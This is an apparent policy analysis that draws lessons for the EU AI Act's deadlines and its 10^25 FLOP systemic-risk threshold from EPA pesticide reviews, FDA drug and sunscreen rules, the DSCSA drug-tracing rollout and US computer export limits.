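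The intermediate targets also helped, since Congress would have known by 1999 if the EPA was falling behind. The EPA has repeatedly missed the deadlines for its air pollution reviews, which have a single due date every five years. Other differences may matter too. For example, an air pollution limit affects far more of the economy than a limit on one pesticide in one food.

The EPA was already reviewing older pesticides for another purpose, and it combined that review with the new programme where it could. Companies carried out tens of thousands of new studies. The Congressional Research Service (2007) notes that Congress had authorised fees on these companies, primarily to speed up the existing review.

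The EPA improved its methods as it worked. In 1996 it mostly assessed pesticides one at a time. The new law required it to consider a person's total exposure through food, water and products used at home, and the combined effect of pesticides that harm the body in the same way. The agency developed new models for this and consulted its scientific advisory panel 58 times in ten years. Its later reviews of limits benefited from these methods, so the fixed deadline for decisions did not force it to use the science of 1996.

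One weakness was that the targets counted easy and difficult limits equally, so an agency under pressure could meet most of a target by doing the easy cases first. The EPA missed the deadline for 84 limits, all for a family of insecticides in the highest-priority group whose combined effects it had to finish assessing.

The EU could use the same approach for the hiring tools that the AI Act exempts. It could require national authorities to examine a third of them by 2029, two-thirds by 2030 and the rest by 2031. To stop authorities from leaving the hardest cases until last, it could measure these shares by the number of applicants screened rather than the number of tools.

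### A fixed backlog and a continuing flow

These schedules worked through lists that governments could largely draw up in advance. The EPA's 9,721 limits were those in force in August 1996, and it didn't count any it set later. An agency that reassesses 1,000 limits a year can finish such a list in less than ten years. Frontier AI is different because developers keep releasing new models. If ten developers each release three models a year and a regulator can thoroughly examine twelve a year, it will have examined 36 out of 90 after three years, and developers will already have replaced many of those 36. A longer transition period doesn't increase the share of models the regulator can examine. It needs more staff, faster tests or a good way to choose which models to examine.

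Chemicals also stay the same while regulators study them. Ethanol, the substance companies registered most often for the 2018 deadline, is the same chemical it was in 1981. A CFC molecule did as much damage to the ozone layer in 1996 as in 1987. Governments only had to keep up with new knowledge about these substances. With nanomaterials, the product changed as well, and REACH took about seven years to catch up.

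The chemicals record is therefore a better guide to some parts of AI law than to others. It applies well to older hiring tools, which will become a fixed group in December 2027, and to general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025, a fixed group that is shrinking as developers retire them. For new frontier models, the Montreal Protocol is still a useful example of how to change a number quickly, but REACH's long deadlines offer little guidance.

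The comparison will be stronger if AI products last longer than people expect. If most employers in 2030 still use hiring tools designed before December 2027, the EU will have a backlog much like the one the 1981 rule left in chemicals, and could clear it the same way.

If test results for one frontier model remain valid for the next, a regulator could concentrate on what has changed, and each new model would need less work. Companies do something similar under REACH when they use data from a related chemical, though not always well. In the 2020 study by Oertel and colleagues, an average of 61% of the arguments for using such data met the formal conditions, 17% did not, and the rest remained undecided.

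The comparison between chemicals and AI models is weaker if small changes to a model often make earlier test results misleading. The AI Office could check this by running the same full set of tests on successive versions of several models. If the results for one version usually predict those for the next, the Office can treat the versions as a family, as chemical regulators do with related substances. If new versions often have dangers that earlier results did not predict, each version will need its own examination, and experience with chemicals will help little in deciding how long that should take.

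## What staged medicines rules achieved

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), like chemical regulators, has had to work through backlogs of products already on sale, once for mainly prescription drugs and once for non-prescription drugs. It has also overseen a ten-year programme that required companies throughout the drug trade to connect their computer systems. All three efforts ran years late, but only the review of non-prescription drugs also left rules that no longer fitted the products.

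### Proving that old drugs worked

From 1938, US law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, but not that it worked. Congress also required proof of effectiveness in October 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects. Companies whose drugs were already approved had two years to gather evidence. From October 1964, the FDA could withdraw drugs that still lacked that evidence.

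Congress set no deadline for the FDA to finish checking the drugs. According to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences and its research council to make a first evaluation of more than 3,400 drugs. The evaluation ran from June 1966 to June 1969. According to an FDA history, thirty panels, each with six experts, rated the drugs on evidence that the companies had submitted. Each panel averaged about three drugs a month.

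The ratings had no legal force. To remove a drug, the FDA had to publish its own conclusion, and the company could ask for a hearing. In 1972 a federal court ruled in American Public Health Association v. Veneman that the FDA was taking too long and ordered it to finish within four years. In 1973 the Supreme Court made removing drugs easier by letting the agency refuse a hearing to a company that had no well-controlled studies to present. The FDA still missed the four-year deadline. By 1984 it had judged 2,225 of the products it had approved in 1962 or earlier to be effective and 1,051, almost a third, to be ineffective, with 167 undecided.

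A few cases took far longer, and the FDA still had some proceedings open in 2022, sixty years after the law changed. Its policy was to let the drugs stay on the market in the meantime, so a company whose drug did not work gained from delay.

The staged rules for medicines were carried out late, though their 1962 legal test, "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, still applies to new drugs. The early deadline for companies achieved little because nobody was ready to examine their evidence when the deadline passed. Congress avoided this problem with pesticides in 1996 by giving the regulator, the EPA, its own staged targets.

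### Rules for drugs sold without a prescription

In 1972 the FDA began a similar review of over-the-counter drugs, such as antacids and sunscreens. There were too many to examine one at a time, so the agency reviewed them by category. For each category it would write a monograph, a rule listing the permitted ingredients, doses and labels. A company that follows the monograph can sell its product without individual approval, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Over-the-Counter (OTC) Drugs* explains.

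No statute set a deadline for the review, and it went slowly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the review in the early 1980s. Its report, *FDA's Approach to Reviewing Over-the-Counter Drugs Is Reasonable, but Progress Is Slow*, put the number of products at 200,000 to 300,000. About ten years in, the FDA had published monographs for 4 of 64 categories and expected to finish in 1990.

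Sunscreens took much longer. The FDA had to make each monograph by formal rulemaking, which meant publishing proposals, answering comments and then issuing a final rule. It published the expert panel's recommendations in 1978. FDA's *Rulemaking History OTC Sunscreen Drug Products* gives the later dates. The agency proposed its own version in 1993 and issued a final rule in 1999, most of which FDA (1999) scheduled to take effect in May 2001. It then extended that date, and at the end of 2001 it suspended part of the rule because it had not settled how to test protection against UVA rays. FDA's *Sunscreen Drug Products for Over-the-Counter Human Use* (2019) again proposed to put a final monograph into effect, 41 years after the panel's report.

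Older ingredients could stay on sale while the sunscreen rule was being written. Before selling a new ingredient, a company had to get it added to the monograph or seek individual approval, which was far more expensive. The list of permitted ingredients was therefore outdated before the overdue rule was finished.

In 2014 Congress passed the Sunscreen Innovation Act, which set deadlines for the FDA to respond on new sunscreen ingredients and let it decide by administrative order instead of through full rulemaking. Within about three months the FDA had responded on all eight pending ingredients, each time saying that it needed more data. GAO found that the companies questioned whether further tests were necessary. They also had little commercial reason to pay for them, since any competitor could use an ingredient once it was on the permitted list. None of the eight was added for more than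 a decade.

The wider reform came in the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law that President Trump signed on 27 March 2020. *An Unofficial Legislative History of Over-the-Counter Monograph Reform* (2021) traces how it came about. GAO reported the same year that FDA officials and outside groups had questioned whether the old process stopped the agency from responding quickly to safety problems. The CARES Act replaced rulemaking with administrative orders for all over-the-counter monographs. If a drug poses an imminent hazard, the FDA can issue an order first and take comments afterwards. The Act also introduced industry fees, which Congress must renew every five years, to pay for reviewers. It gave companies that fund certain new human studies 18 months of exclusive sales.

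In June 2026 the FDA added bemotrizinol, one of the eight, and described this as the first expansion of sunscreen options in 20 years (FDA, 2026). CBS News' *New sunscreen ingredient wins FDA approval after years of delay* notes that people in Europe, Japan and South Korea had been able to buy it for years. A company first asked the FDA to consider it in the mid-2000s. The agency published its proposed order in December 2025 and made its decision about six months later. Going from proposal to decision took six years for the sunscreen monograph in the 1990s, although that rule covered a whole category rather than a single ingredient.

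Removing ingredients has been slower. In 2019 the FDA proposed to exclude two old ones, aminobenzoic acid and trolamine salicylate, on safety grounds, but it was only removing them in 2026, according to Personal Care Insights' *US FDA eliminates outdated UV filters as regulatory modernization continues* (2026).

So the last stage of an update has become faster, at least for one ingredient. The sunscreen history also fits well with the claim that a regulator needs evidence, power and a deadline to keep a rule current. Before 2014 the FDA had only a slow power to update the list and no deadline. From 2014 it had a faster power and a deadline but lacked the evidence, and the list didn't change. The FDA added bemotrizinol once it had all three. But orders, fees and exclusive sales all began in 2020, so nobody can yet tell how much each contributed.

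### Ten years to trace a package

Congress passed the Drug Supply Chain Security Act (DSCSA) in November 2013 to keep counterfeit and stolen medicines out of pharmacies. Under the full system, every package has its own serial number, and each company that sells the package sends the buyer an electronic record containing that number. Investigators can follow these records from a suspicious package back to the manufacturer.

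The statute, reproduced in FDA's *Title II of the Drug Quality and Security Act*, phased in its requirements over ten years. From January 2015, manufacturers and wholesalers had to pass on records of each sale, on paper if they preferred, and trade only with authorised partners. Manufacturers had until November 2017 to put a serial number on every package. Wholesalers had until November 2019 to start checking the numbers on returned packages before reselling them. Electronic tracing of every package was due on 27 November 2023.

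The FDA gave manufacturers an extra year before enforcing the serial number requirement. It postponed wholesalers' checks on returned packages four times, in 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024, for a total delay of almost six years.

Three months before the final date, the FDA announced that it would not enforce electronic tracing for a year after that date. Its *DSCSA compliance policies establish 1-year stabilization period for implementing electronic systems* (2023) explains that the agency wanted to avoid disrupting the supply of medicines, and warns companies not to treat the year as a reason to delay. In October 2024, with that year almost over, companies were still finding missing or wrong data in their records. The FDA then granted further exemptions that ended on different dates for different groups.

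| Group | Date in the 2013 law | Date after all delays | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | 27 November 2023 | 27 May 2025 | 18 months |
| Wholesalers | 27 November 2023 | 27 August 2025 | 21 months |
| Larger pharmacies | 27 November 2023 | 27 November 2025 | 24 months |
| Pharmacies whose owner has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians | 27 November 2023 | 27 November 2027 | 48 months |

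The FDA caused part of the delay. The law required companies to exchange data according to standards in FDA guidance, which was to take effect no earlier than a year after it became final. The FDA finalized the guidance on 6 September 2023, less than three months before the deadline, according to its *Drug Supply Chain Security Act Law and Policies*. Congress could have made the deadline depend on when the standards were final, much as the EU made the start of its Clinical Trials Regulation depend on a working database.

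Companies did have some guidance, however. Regulatory Focus' *Pharma trading partners have significant work ahead* notes that the FDA's November 2014 draft had already recommended an international data standard, EPCIS. By 2021, 88% of manufacturers in an industry survey were using the same version of it. A harder problem was that no company could finish alone. A wholesaler's system is of little use until its suppliers send it accurate data, and a shipment with faulty data may have to wait in a warehouse while patients need the drug.

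The delay also left a gap in drug tracing. The older rules required sellers to pass on a history of a drug's previous sales. Electronic tracing was supposed to replace that duty on 27 November 2023. The FDA postponed enforcement of the new system, but the statute still ended the old duty on that date. For at least eighteen months, companies did not have to supply the history and could operate without electronic tracing.

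This programme ran late, but its requirements did not become outdated. The law specified a type of barcode but let the FDA allow other technologies through guidance. It also let the agency revise the data standards and barred it from requiring particular business systems in any regulations it wrote. Serial numbers on packages are as useful for catching counterfeits now as they were in 2013.

### Small pharmacies in November 2026

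At the end of November 2026, small pharmacies were still exempt from electronic tracing. Their exemption was due to expire on 27 November, but on 6 August the FDA extended it to 27 November 2027. According to the FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*, a pharmacy qualifies without applying if its owner was below the staff limit on 27 November 2026.

The reason for the extension was a study that the FDA should have finished long before. The 2013 law required an independent firm to assess by May 2022 whether small pharmacies could obtain, afford and use the necessary equipment, so that the results would be available well before the tracing deadline. In August 2023 the FDA was still asking pharmacies what the study should cover, according to Regulatory Focus' *FDA wants feedback on small dispensers' DSCSA tracking readiness* (2023). In 2024 it published *Proposed Small Dispensers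 Assessment Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*, a notice inviting comments on a planned survey. The survey opened in August 2026, and *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026), by the independent pharmacy group NCPA, reports more than 500 responses.

The new date leaves little time to spare. Once the FDA receives the finished assessment, it has 30 days to publish it and 180 days to hold a public meeting. If the agency uses all 180 days, it must receive the assessment by the end of May 2027 to hold the meeting before the exemption ends, and it would then have no time to act on what it heard.

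Small pharmacies must still obey the law's earlier duties, such as buying only from authorised sellers and investigating suspicious products. *A Refill on Relief* (2026), by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes a warning letter that the FDA sent to Pure Indulgence Aesthetics in April 2026. The business had handled products without the required identifier and could not show that it had dealt only with authorised partners. Because Congress had divided the law into steps, the FDA could enforce these basic duties while the most difficult one was on hold.

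### What the extensions did to companies

The tracing programme provides some evidence for Kaplow's argument that an expected delay discourages preparation. The Healthcare Distribution Alliance, which represents wholesalers, surveyed 40 manufacturers and 24 distributors in 2021, after the FDA had postponed the checks on returned packages. *Pandemic has challenged industry's implementation of DSCSA* (Eglovitch, 2021) quotes the Alliance's conclusion that some companies thought they could "take their foot off the gas" and put off investments needed for full electronic tracing in 2023. The checks on returns were a separate duty, so delaying one part of the schedule had weakened preparation for another. The pandemic was also distracting companies, and the survey did not separate its effect from that of the delay.

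By June 2025, the median accuracy of the data exchanged by the same trade group's members was 98.5%, according to *Most distributors met DSCSA requirements by August deadline* (Eglovitch, 2025). The group's chief executive attributed this accuracy to the extensions. Manufacturers and most wholesalers went on to meet their 2025 deadlines.

Both accounts are plausible because they concern different stages of the work. In 2020 many companies had not yet built their systems, and the postponement gave them a reason to wait. By late 2024 many had connected and were correcting errors they could find only by exchanging real data. At an error rate of 1.5%, a wholesaler that handles a million packages a week would still have 15,000 with faulty records.

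Partnership for DSCSA Governance's *DSCSA Implementation Survey Results* (2025) suggests how the delays affected companies that had prepared on time. In June 2024, seven months after the original deadline, only 4% of surveyed wholesalers routinely received complete data from at least 80% of their suppliers. A wholesaler that had finished its system by November 2023 would therefore have paid for a system it could barely use, and would have had to keep its older methods running as well. By September 2025, the share of wholesalers receiving complete data from that many suppliers had risen to 93%. The samples were small and changed between surveys (26 wholesalers in the first and 16 in the last), but the few companies that answered every survey showed the same trend.

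Much of the progress came close to a compliance date. Between June and September 2025, the share of pharmacies receiving complete data for at least 80% of the products they bought rose from 35% to 72%. The pharmacies' own deadline was still more than two months away, but their suppliers' exemption had just ended. More pharmacies answered the September survey, which may explain some of the rise. Still, such a rise would be expected if pharmacies had been waiting for wholesalers to send data.

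The exemptions in the FDA's letter of 9 October 2024 treated prepared companies somewhat better than the earlier grace period had. They covered only companies that had connected to their partners or could document that they had tried. A company that had done nothing was supposed to comply immediately. The FDA also set the deadlines in the order drugs move, from manufacturer to wholesaler to pharmacy, so each group could start receiving data before its own deadline. The weakness was that companies judged for themselves whether they qualified and did not have to notify the FDA.

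### Which lessons carry over to AI developers

The strongest reason for extending the tracing deadlines was that each company depended on its suppliers and customers. This reason hardly applies to frontier AI developers, who can assess their models' risks or report an incident without waiting for a competitor to finish its software. Companies further down the chain are more dependent. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, needs information about the model inside it. The AI Act already orders its dates sensibly for this, since developers' documentation duties start more than two years before those of hiring-tool providers. To find out whether this order helps, researchers could ask the providers in 2027 which parts of their documentation they still cannot complete for lack of information from the developer.

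A regulator could also run a conditional extension better than the FDA did, because there are few frontier developers. The FDA could not easily inspect every pharmacy's plans, but the AI Office could ask each frontier developer for evidence of the work it had done and give more time only for the parts the developer could not finish. There are too many hiring-tool providers for that, and the EU gave them all the same sixteen extra months whether or not they had started work.

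The effectiveness review shows how disputes with large companies can delay enforcement. Drug makers could keep selling a product while they contested the FDA's findings, and a few proceedings lasted for decades. A much shorter delay would give a frontier AI developer time to replace the disputed model. If it releases a new model every four months and a dispute takes a year, it will have released three newer models by the time the regulator wins. A decision would have more effect if it also covered later models with the same problem, or if the developer had to comply with the regulator's finding during an appeal.

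Sunscreens offer the best evidence on whether to change the legal instrument or the deadline. An earlier deadline alone would not have added bemotrizinol to the list, and quicker orders did not add it until the FDA had enough data. In AI, developers hold much of the relevant evidence and have less reason to share it. A sunscreen company submits test results because it wants permission to sell something, whereas a developer that shows its model to be more dangerous than the rules assume can expect stricter rules. The power to update rules quickly will therefore do little for frontier AI unless the regulator can also demand the evidence, as the Commission now can.

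The over-the-counter reform will become a better test as the FDA handles more requests. For each ingredient, researchers could measure the time from the submission of complete data to the final decision, and compare it with similar cases before 2020. If that time has fallen across many ingredients, the change of legal instrument helped. Any improvement that comes instead from companies submitting better data, because they can now earn exclusive sales, will occur mostly before submission.

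The AI Act allows a similar comparison, because the EU can change different parts of its rules for frontier models by revising the code of practice, adopting a delegated act or passing an amendment. When an incident or a new kind of model exposes a gap in the rules, researchers could record when officials had good evidence of it and when the relevant text changed. If revisions to the code regularly come within months while amendments take years, the choice of instrument greatly affects how quickly the rules change. If the code also stays unchanged for years after officials have good evidence of a gap, the delay has another cause, such as a staff shortage or reluctance to act.

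## Whether thresholds are updated in time

The AI Act's compute threshold already allows part of that comparison. Negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, and the European Commission has had the power to change the threshold since August 2024. By January 2025, governments were asking it to do so. Almost two years later, the threshold appears unchanged.

### How a model enters the systemic-risk category

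According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The total includes FLOP used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

Outsiders usually estimate a model's training compute by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in its training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is nearly four times the threshold of 10^25. Outsiders can also estimate compute from the hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, but run at 40% of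 that speed in practice, would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

Developers plan training runs in advance, so they usually know beforehand that a model will pass the threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. *Training compute thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes earlier notification, when the developer commits computing resources to the run.

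The provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The maker of a large video generator, for example, might argue that it cannot help anyone write malware or design a pathogen. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays classified as a systemic-risk model.

To designate a model that falls below the threshold, the Commission uses criteria such as size, benchmark results and number of users. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The provider therefore has to justify taking a model above 10^25 FLOP out of the category, while the Commission has to justify including one below it. A regulator with few staff will probably do that rarely, so the threshold matters a lot even though it only creates a presumption.

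### The shortest route to a new number

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it sets no deadline for the Commission to consider whether a change is needed.

Article 97, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, governs the procedure. Suppose the Commission decides on 1 January to raise the threshold. It drafts a delegated act, consults experts from every member state, and normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment. If this takes two months, which would be quick, the Commission can adopt the act on 1 March and notify the Parliament and the Council the same day.

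Neither institution can rewrite the act. If neither objects, the new threshold can enter into force at the start of June, or in September if one of them extends the objection period. The act can take effect sooner if both institutions tell the Commission early that they will not object. Without early clearance, the realistic minimum is therefore about five months, or about eight with an extension.

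A procedure of five to eight months could keep the threshold within a factor of ten of the largest models, where it already was in 2023, as long as the Commission started promptly. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 1.9 in five months and 2.7 in eight.

### Two years of requests

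France asked for an update to the threshold in a paper dated 20 January 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex. It wanted the new threshold in place by 2 August, when the duties on general-purpose models would start to apply. If the Parliament or the Council had extended its objection period, the Commission would have needed to adopt the act within two weeks of the French paper to meet that date.

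In the same month, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model trained with relatively little computation. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that DeepSeek's rise had led EU policymakers to consider changing the threshold. The legal publisher LexisNexis (2025) noted in February that the draft code of practice could have little effect if models were misclassified.

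Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by July the Commission planned to inform member states about an update to the threshold at a meeting on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported revising the threshold and also giving providers a way to rebut the classification. The Commission preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

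The amendment that the Commission proposed in November 2025 left the threshold unchanged. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained about this to Euronews (2025).

In February 2026 an internal document listed the Commission's priorities for secondary legislation under the Act. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had moved the criteria for designating individual models down the list. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), which summarises the same document, lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. But the Commission had still made no commitment by April, when Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

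The Commission did complete the first item on the list, an implementing act on how it evaluates models and conducts enforcement proceedings. Putting this first was sensible because the Commission needed those procedures before it could use its new powers in August. On 27 July 2026, Article 51 still contained the 10^25 threshold, and no amendment appears to have followed by early December.

The Commission had time to update the threshold by delegated act, even with an extension, because more than ten months passed between the planned September briefing and the start of enforcement. The full legislative amendment of 2026, which involved far more politics, took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. The Commission may have lacked staff, or it may have decided that the existing threshold was better than the alternatives, but it published no decision that would show which.

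Erben and colleagues propose regular review periods, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. This would set a deadline, which Article 51(3) lacks and which the Commission also seems to have lacked for nanomaterials under REACH.

### Counting the models above 10^25

Pressure to update the threshold comes partly from the growing number of models that reach it. When negotiators settled the text, four models on a list kept by the research group Epoch AI had reached 10^25 FLOP: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. By mid-2025, 33 models from twelve developers had reached it. Epoch thought another 22 models were below the threshold but could not confidently rule them out.

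In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how the number of frontier AI models would grow. They projected how much computing power developers would use for training each year, then divided it among large and small models based on the pattern in past years. They repeated this under different assumptions to produce a range of forecasts.

| | Median forecast above 10^25 FLOP | Median forecast above 10^26 FLOP |
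|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 77 | – |
| End of 2028 | 165 (90% range 103 to 306) | 81 (90% range 45 to 148) |

Epoch's count is broadly consistent with the forecast for 2026. During 2024, developers announced about two models a month above 10^25 FLOP. At that pace after June 2025, the list would reach 69 by the end of 2026, so the forecast total of 77 requires only slightly faster growth. This is a weak test, because Epoch's public list stops in mid-2025 and most of the acceleration that Kumar and Manning predict comes later. Developers would have to release almost four such models a month for the total to rise from 77 to the forecast 165 in two years.

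The count is uncertain because developers often keep their training compute secret, so Epoch has to infer it from other evidence, including benchmark scores. When Epoch tested the benchmark method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Twelve of the 33 models have estimates no more than 2.2 times the threshold, so an error of that size could mean they are actually below it. For some of the twelve, however, Epoch had more direct evidence, such as the developer's own figures.

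A cumulative total also overstates the regulator's work. Developers have retired some of the older models, and some of the others are not sold in Europe. A developer can also reuse much of a risk assessment for several models. Even so, 77 models would be about two for each member of the 36-person evaluation unit that Stan described.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would sharply reduce the number of models covered, but only temporarily. Kumar and Manning's median estimate is 77 models above 10^25 at the end of 2026 and 81 above 10^26 at the end of 2028. A tenfold increase would therefore give the Commission about two years before it again had as many models to supervise as it does now.

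Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure ranges from 61 in the low scenario to 528 in the high one, but the number of models grows in every scenario. Epoch concludes that regulators must either raise such thresholds over time or cope with many more models.

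Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark partly anticipated this in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. He guessed that many companies had already spent more than $10 million on a training run, but that very few had spent $100 million. So far, the number of models has grown more than the number of companies.

### Why raising the threshold is disputed

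The presumption can apply to a weaker model but not to a stronger one, as two models available in January 2025 show. Epoch estimates that Mistral Large 2, a French model, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about twice the threshold. DeepSeek's R1 was much better at mathematics but fell below the threshold. It was built on a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. The additional training that turned that model into R1 took far less compute.

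A higher threshold would remove the presumption for Mistral, but it would still not cover R1. It would also remove the presumption for many models that were at or near the frontier at the time. Epoch gives numerical estimates of training compute for 25 of its 33 models, and only two of these, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26. If the Commission had raised the threshold tenfold in the summer of 2025, the presumption would no longer have applied to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.

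Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must monitor their models after release and report serious incidents. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, points out that providers of other general-purpose models have no comparable duties. The Commission would therefore learn less about whether it had been right to drop a model from the systemic-risk category.

Part of the disagreement is about what the threshold is for. Suppose it is meant to cover any model with some dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through producing a pathogen, and that training such a model took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If better methods cut the required computation by two-thirds each year, a developer could train such a model with about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP by December 2026. The threshold would have to fall 27-fold to keep covering models with that ability.

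If the purpose is instead to cover the most advanced models, the threshold must rise with their training compute. If that compute grew 4.4-fold a year from December 2023, the threshold would need to be about 8.5 × 10^26 by December 2026. Growth may have been slower. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the threshold would be about 1.6 × 10^26, still more than 400 times the threshold that would cover the dangerous ability.

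The Act fits the second purpose better, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But a model does not become safer when a competitor trains a larger one. Article 51(3) mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold, but does not specify whether to raise or lower it.

Neither number would deal with reasoning models because, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training*, existing thresholds do not count computation at the time of use.

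The Commission could raise the threshold to remove ordinary models from the category, then add smaller models with unusual abilities through individual designation. Its February 2026 decision to postpone work on the designation criteria may therefore matter as much as its failure to change the threshold. If it raised the threshold first, companies would get relief immediately, but models like R1 would stay outside the category until officials had time to examine them.

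### The American limit on exported computers

The United States has much longer experience of revising a computing threshold. During and after the Cold War, it restricted exports of powerful computers, which other countries could use to design nuclear weapons or break codes. From January 1996, companies needed a licence to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to civilian buyers in China, Russia, India and certain other countries. The limit for military buyers was lower.

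By 1999, desktop computers had reached the performance limit in US export rules. Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4 as a supercomputer that year because the rules treated it as one. Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the limit for civilian buyers five times in two and a half years.

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
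| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, an average of one doubling about every 16 months. The executive branch could change the limit quickly once it chose to, but it left the first one in place for more than three years.

GAO questioned the government's reasons for the changes. In 1998 it found that the government had relied on a study with little evidence for its claim that exports of such computers could no longer be controlled, and had not analysed the threat from selling them to countries of concern. GAO was still asking for more thorough analysis after the 2002 increase.

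In December 2000 GAO also concluded that the controls were ineffective because buyers could link many permitted computers together to exceed the limit for a single machine. It considered MTOPS, the measure used to set that limit, outdated. The government raised the MTOPS limit twice more before replacing the measure in 2006.

Officials could revise the number within months, but took more than five years to change what it measured. The frequent increases helped manufacturers by keeping ordinary computers out of the licensing system, but they did not restore the link between the number and the military uses that worried the government.

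The same could easily happen with training compute. Every increase in the export limit helped companies that wanted to sell computers, and the companies and governments pressing the EU for a change also want a higher threshold. Developers have little reason to ask for a lower threshold or a new measure that covers more of their models. If the Commission acts only when it faces enough complaints, its updates will probably all raise the threshold.

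### California's annual review

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The state's Department of Technology must assess each year whether the law's definitions still make sense and recommend changes to the legislature. The first report is due by 1 January 2027.

The department cannot change the definitions itself. If it recommends a new threshold in January 2027 and legislators agree immediately, they still have to pass a bill, which would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. That delay of about a year is more than twice as long as the shortest EU procedure. But California, unlike the EU, sets a deadline for officials to publish an opinion. Legislators considering a change will therefore have either an official recommendation to cite or an explanation of why no change is needed.

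SB 1047, the earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to issue regulations updating the bill's compute thresholds by January 2027 and every year after that. The legislature kept the annual schedule in SB 53 but dropped the agency's power to update the thresholds itself.

### Tests based on money or on the largest model

SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York also uses a $500 million revenue test. Accountants already measure revenue, and it stays meaningful even if developers change how they build models. The test also spares small companies and universities. But revenue is weak evidence of what a model can do, so a new company with wealthy investors and no customers could train a very dangerous model and stay below the threshold.

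A threshold based on training cost becomes outdated more slowly than one based on computation alone, because the same money buys more FLOP each year as chips become cheaper. SB 1047 combined the two, covering a model only if its training exceeded a compute threshold and also cost more than $100 million. Epoch reports that spending on the largest training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year, so it takes about 32 months to rise tenfold. Training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year and takes about 19 months. But a company has more freedom in how it calculates costs than in how it counts operations, especially if it makes its own chips or spreads the cost of failed experiments over several models.

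Bommasani and colleagues mention the number of users as another possible measure. This number would reflect how many people a failure could affect, but developers learn it only after release, which is too late for duties such as testing a model beforehand.

Legislators could also tie the threshold to the largest training run, so that it rises without a new decision each time. Kumar and Manning examined a rule that covers every model whose training run is at least a tenth the size of the largest so far. They expect it to cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, whereas the number passing a fixed threshold increases every year. That steady number is the rule's main advantage for an office with a fixed budget.

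The largest model on Epoch's mid-2025 list was Grok-3, trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold would have been a tenth of that, 4.6 × 10^25, and six of the 25 models with numerical estimates would have met or exceeded it. GPT-4o would have fallen below it, even though millions of people were using it. A single company can also release its competitors from their duties by training a model large enough to raise the threshold above theirs, and the regulator has to know how much compute that model used.

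A moving threshold works better for deciding which models a regulator should examine first than for deciding which are safe enough to leave alone. Incident reporting takes little effort from a provider when nothing goes wrong, so a legislature could require it for every model above a low fixed threshold and reserve intensive testing for models near the frontier.

### Judging the Commission's use of its power

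The Act already requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list would be more informative if it also recorded how each model entered the category and how many providers had tried to rebut the presumption.

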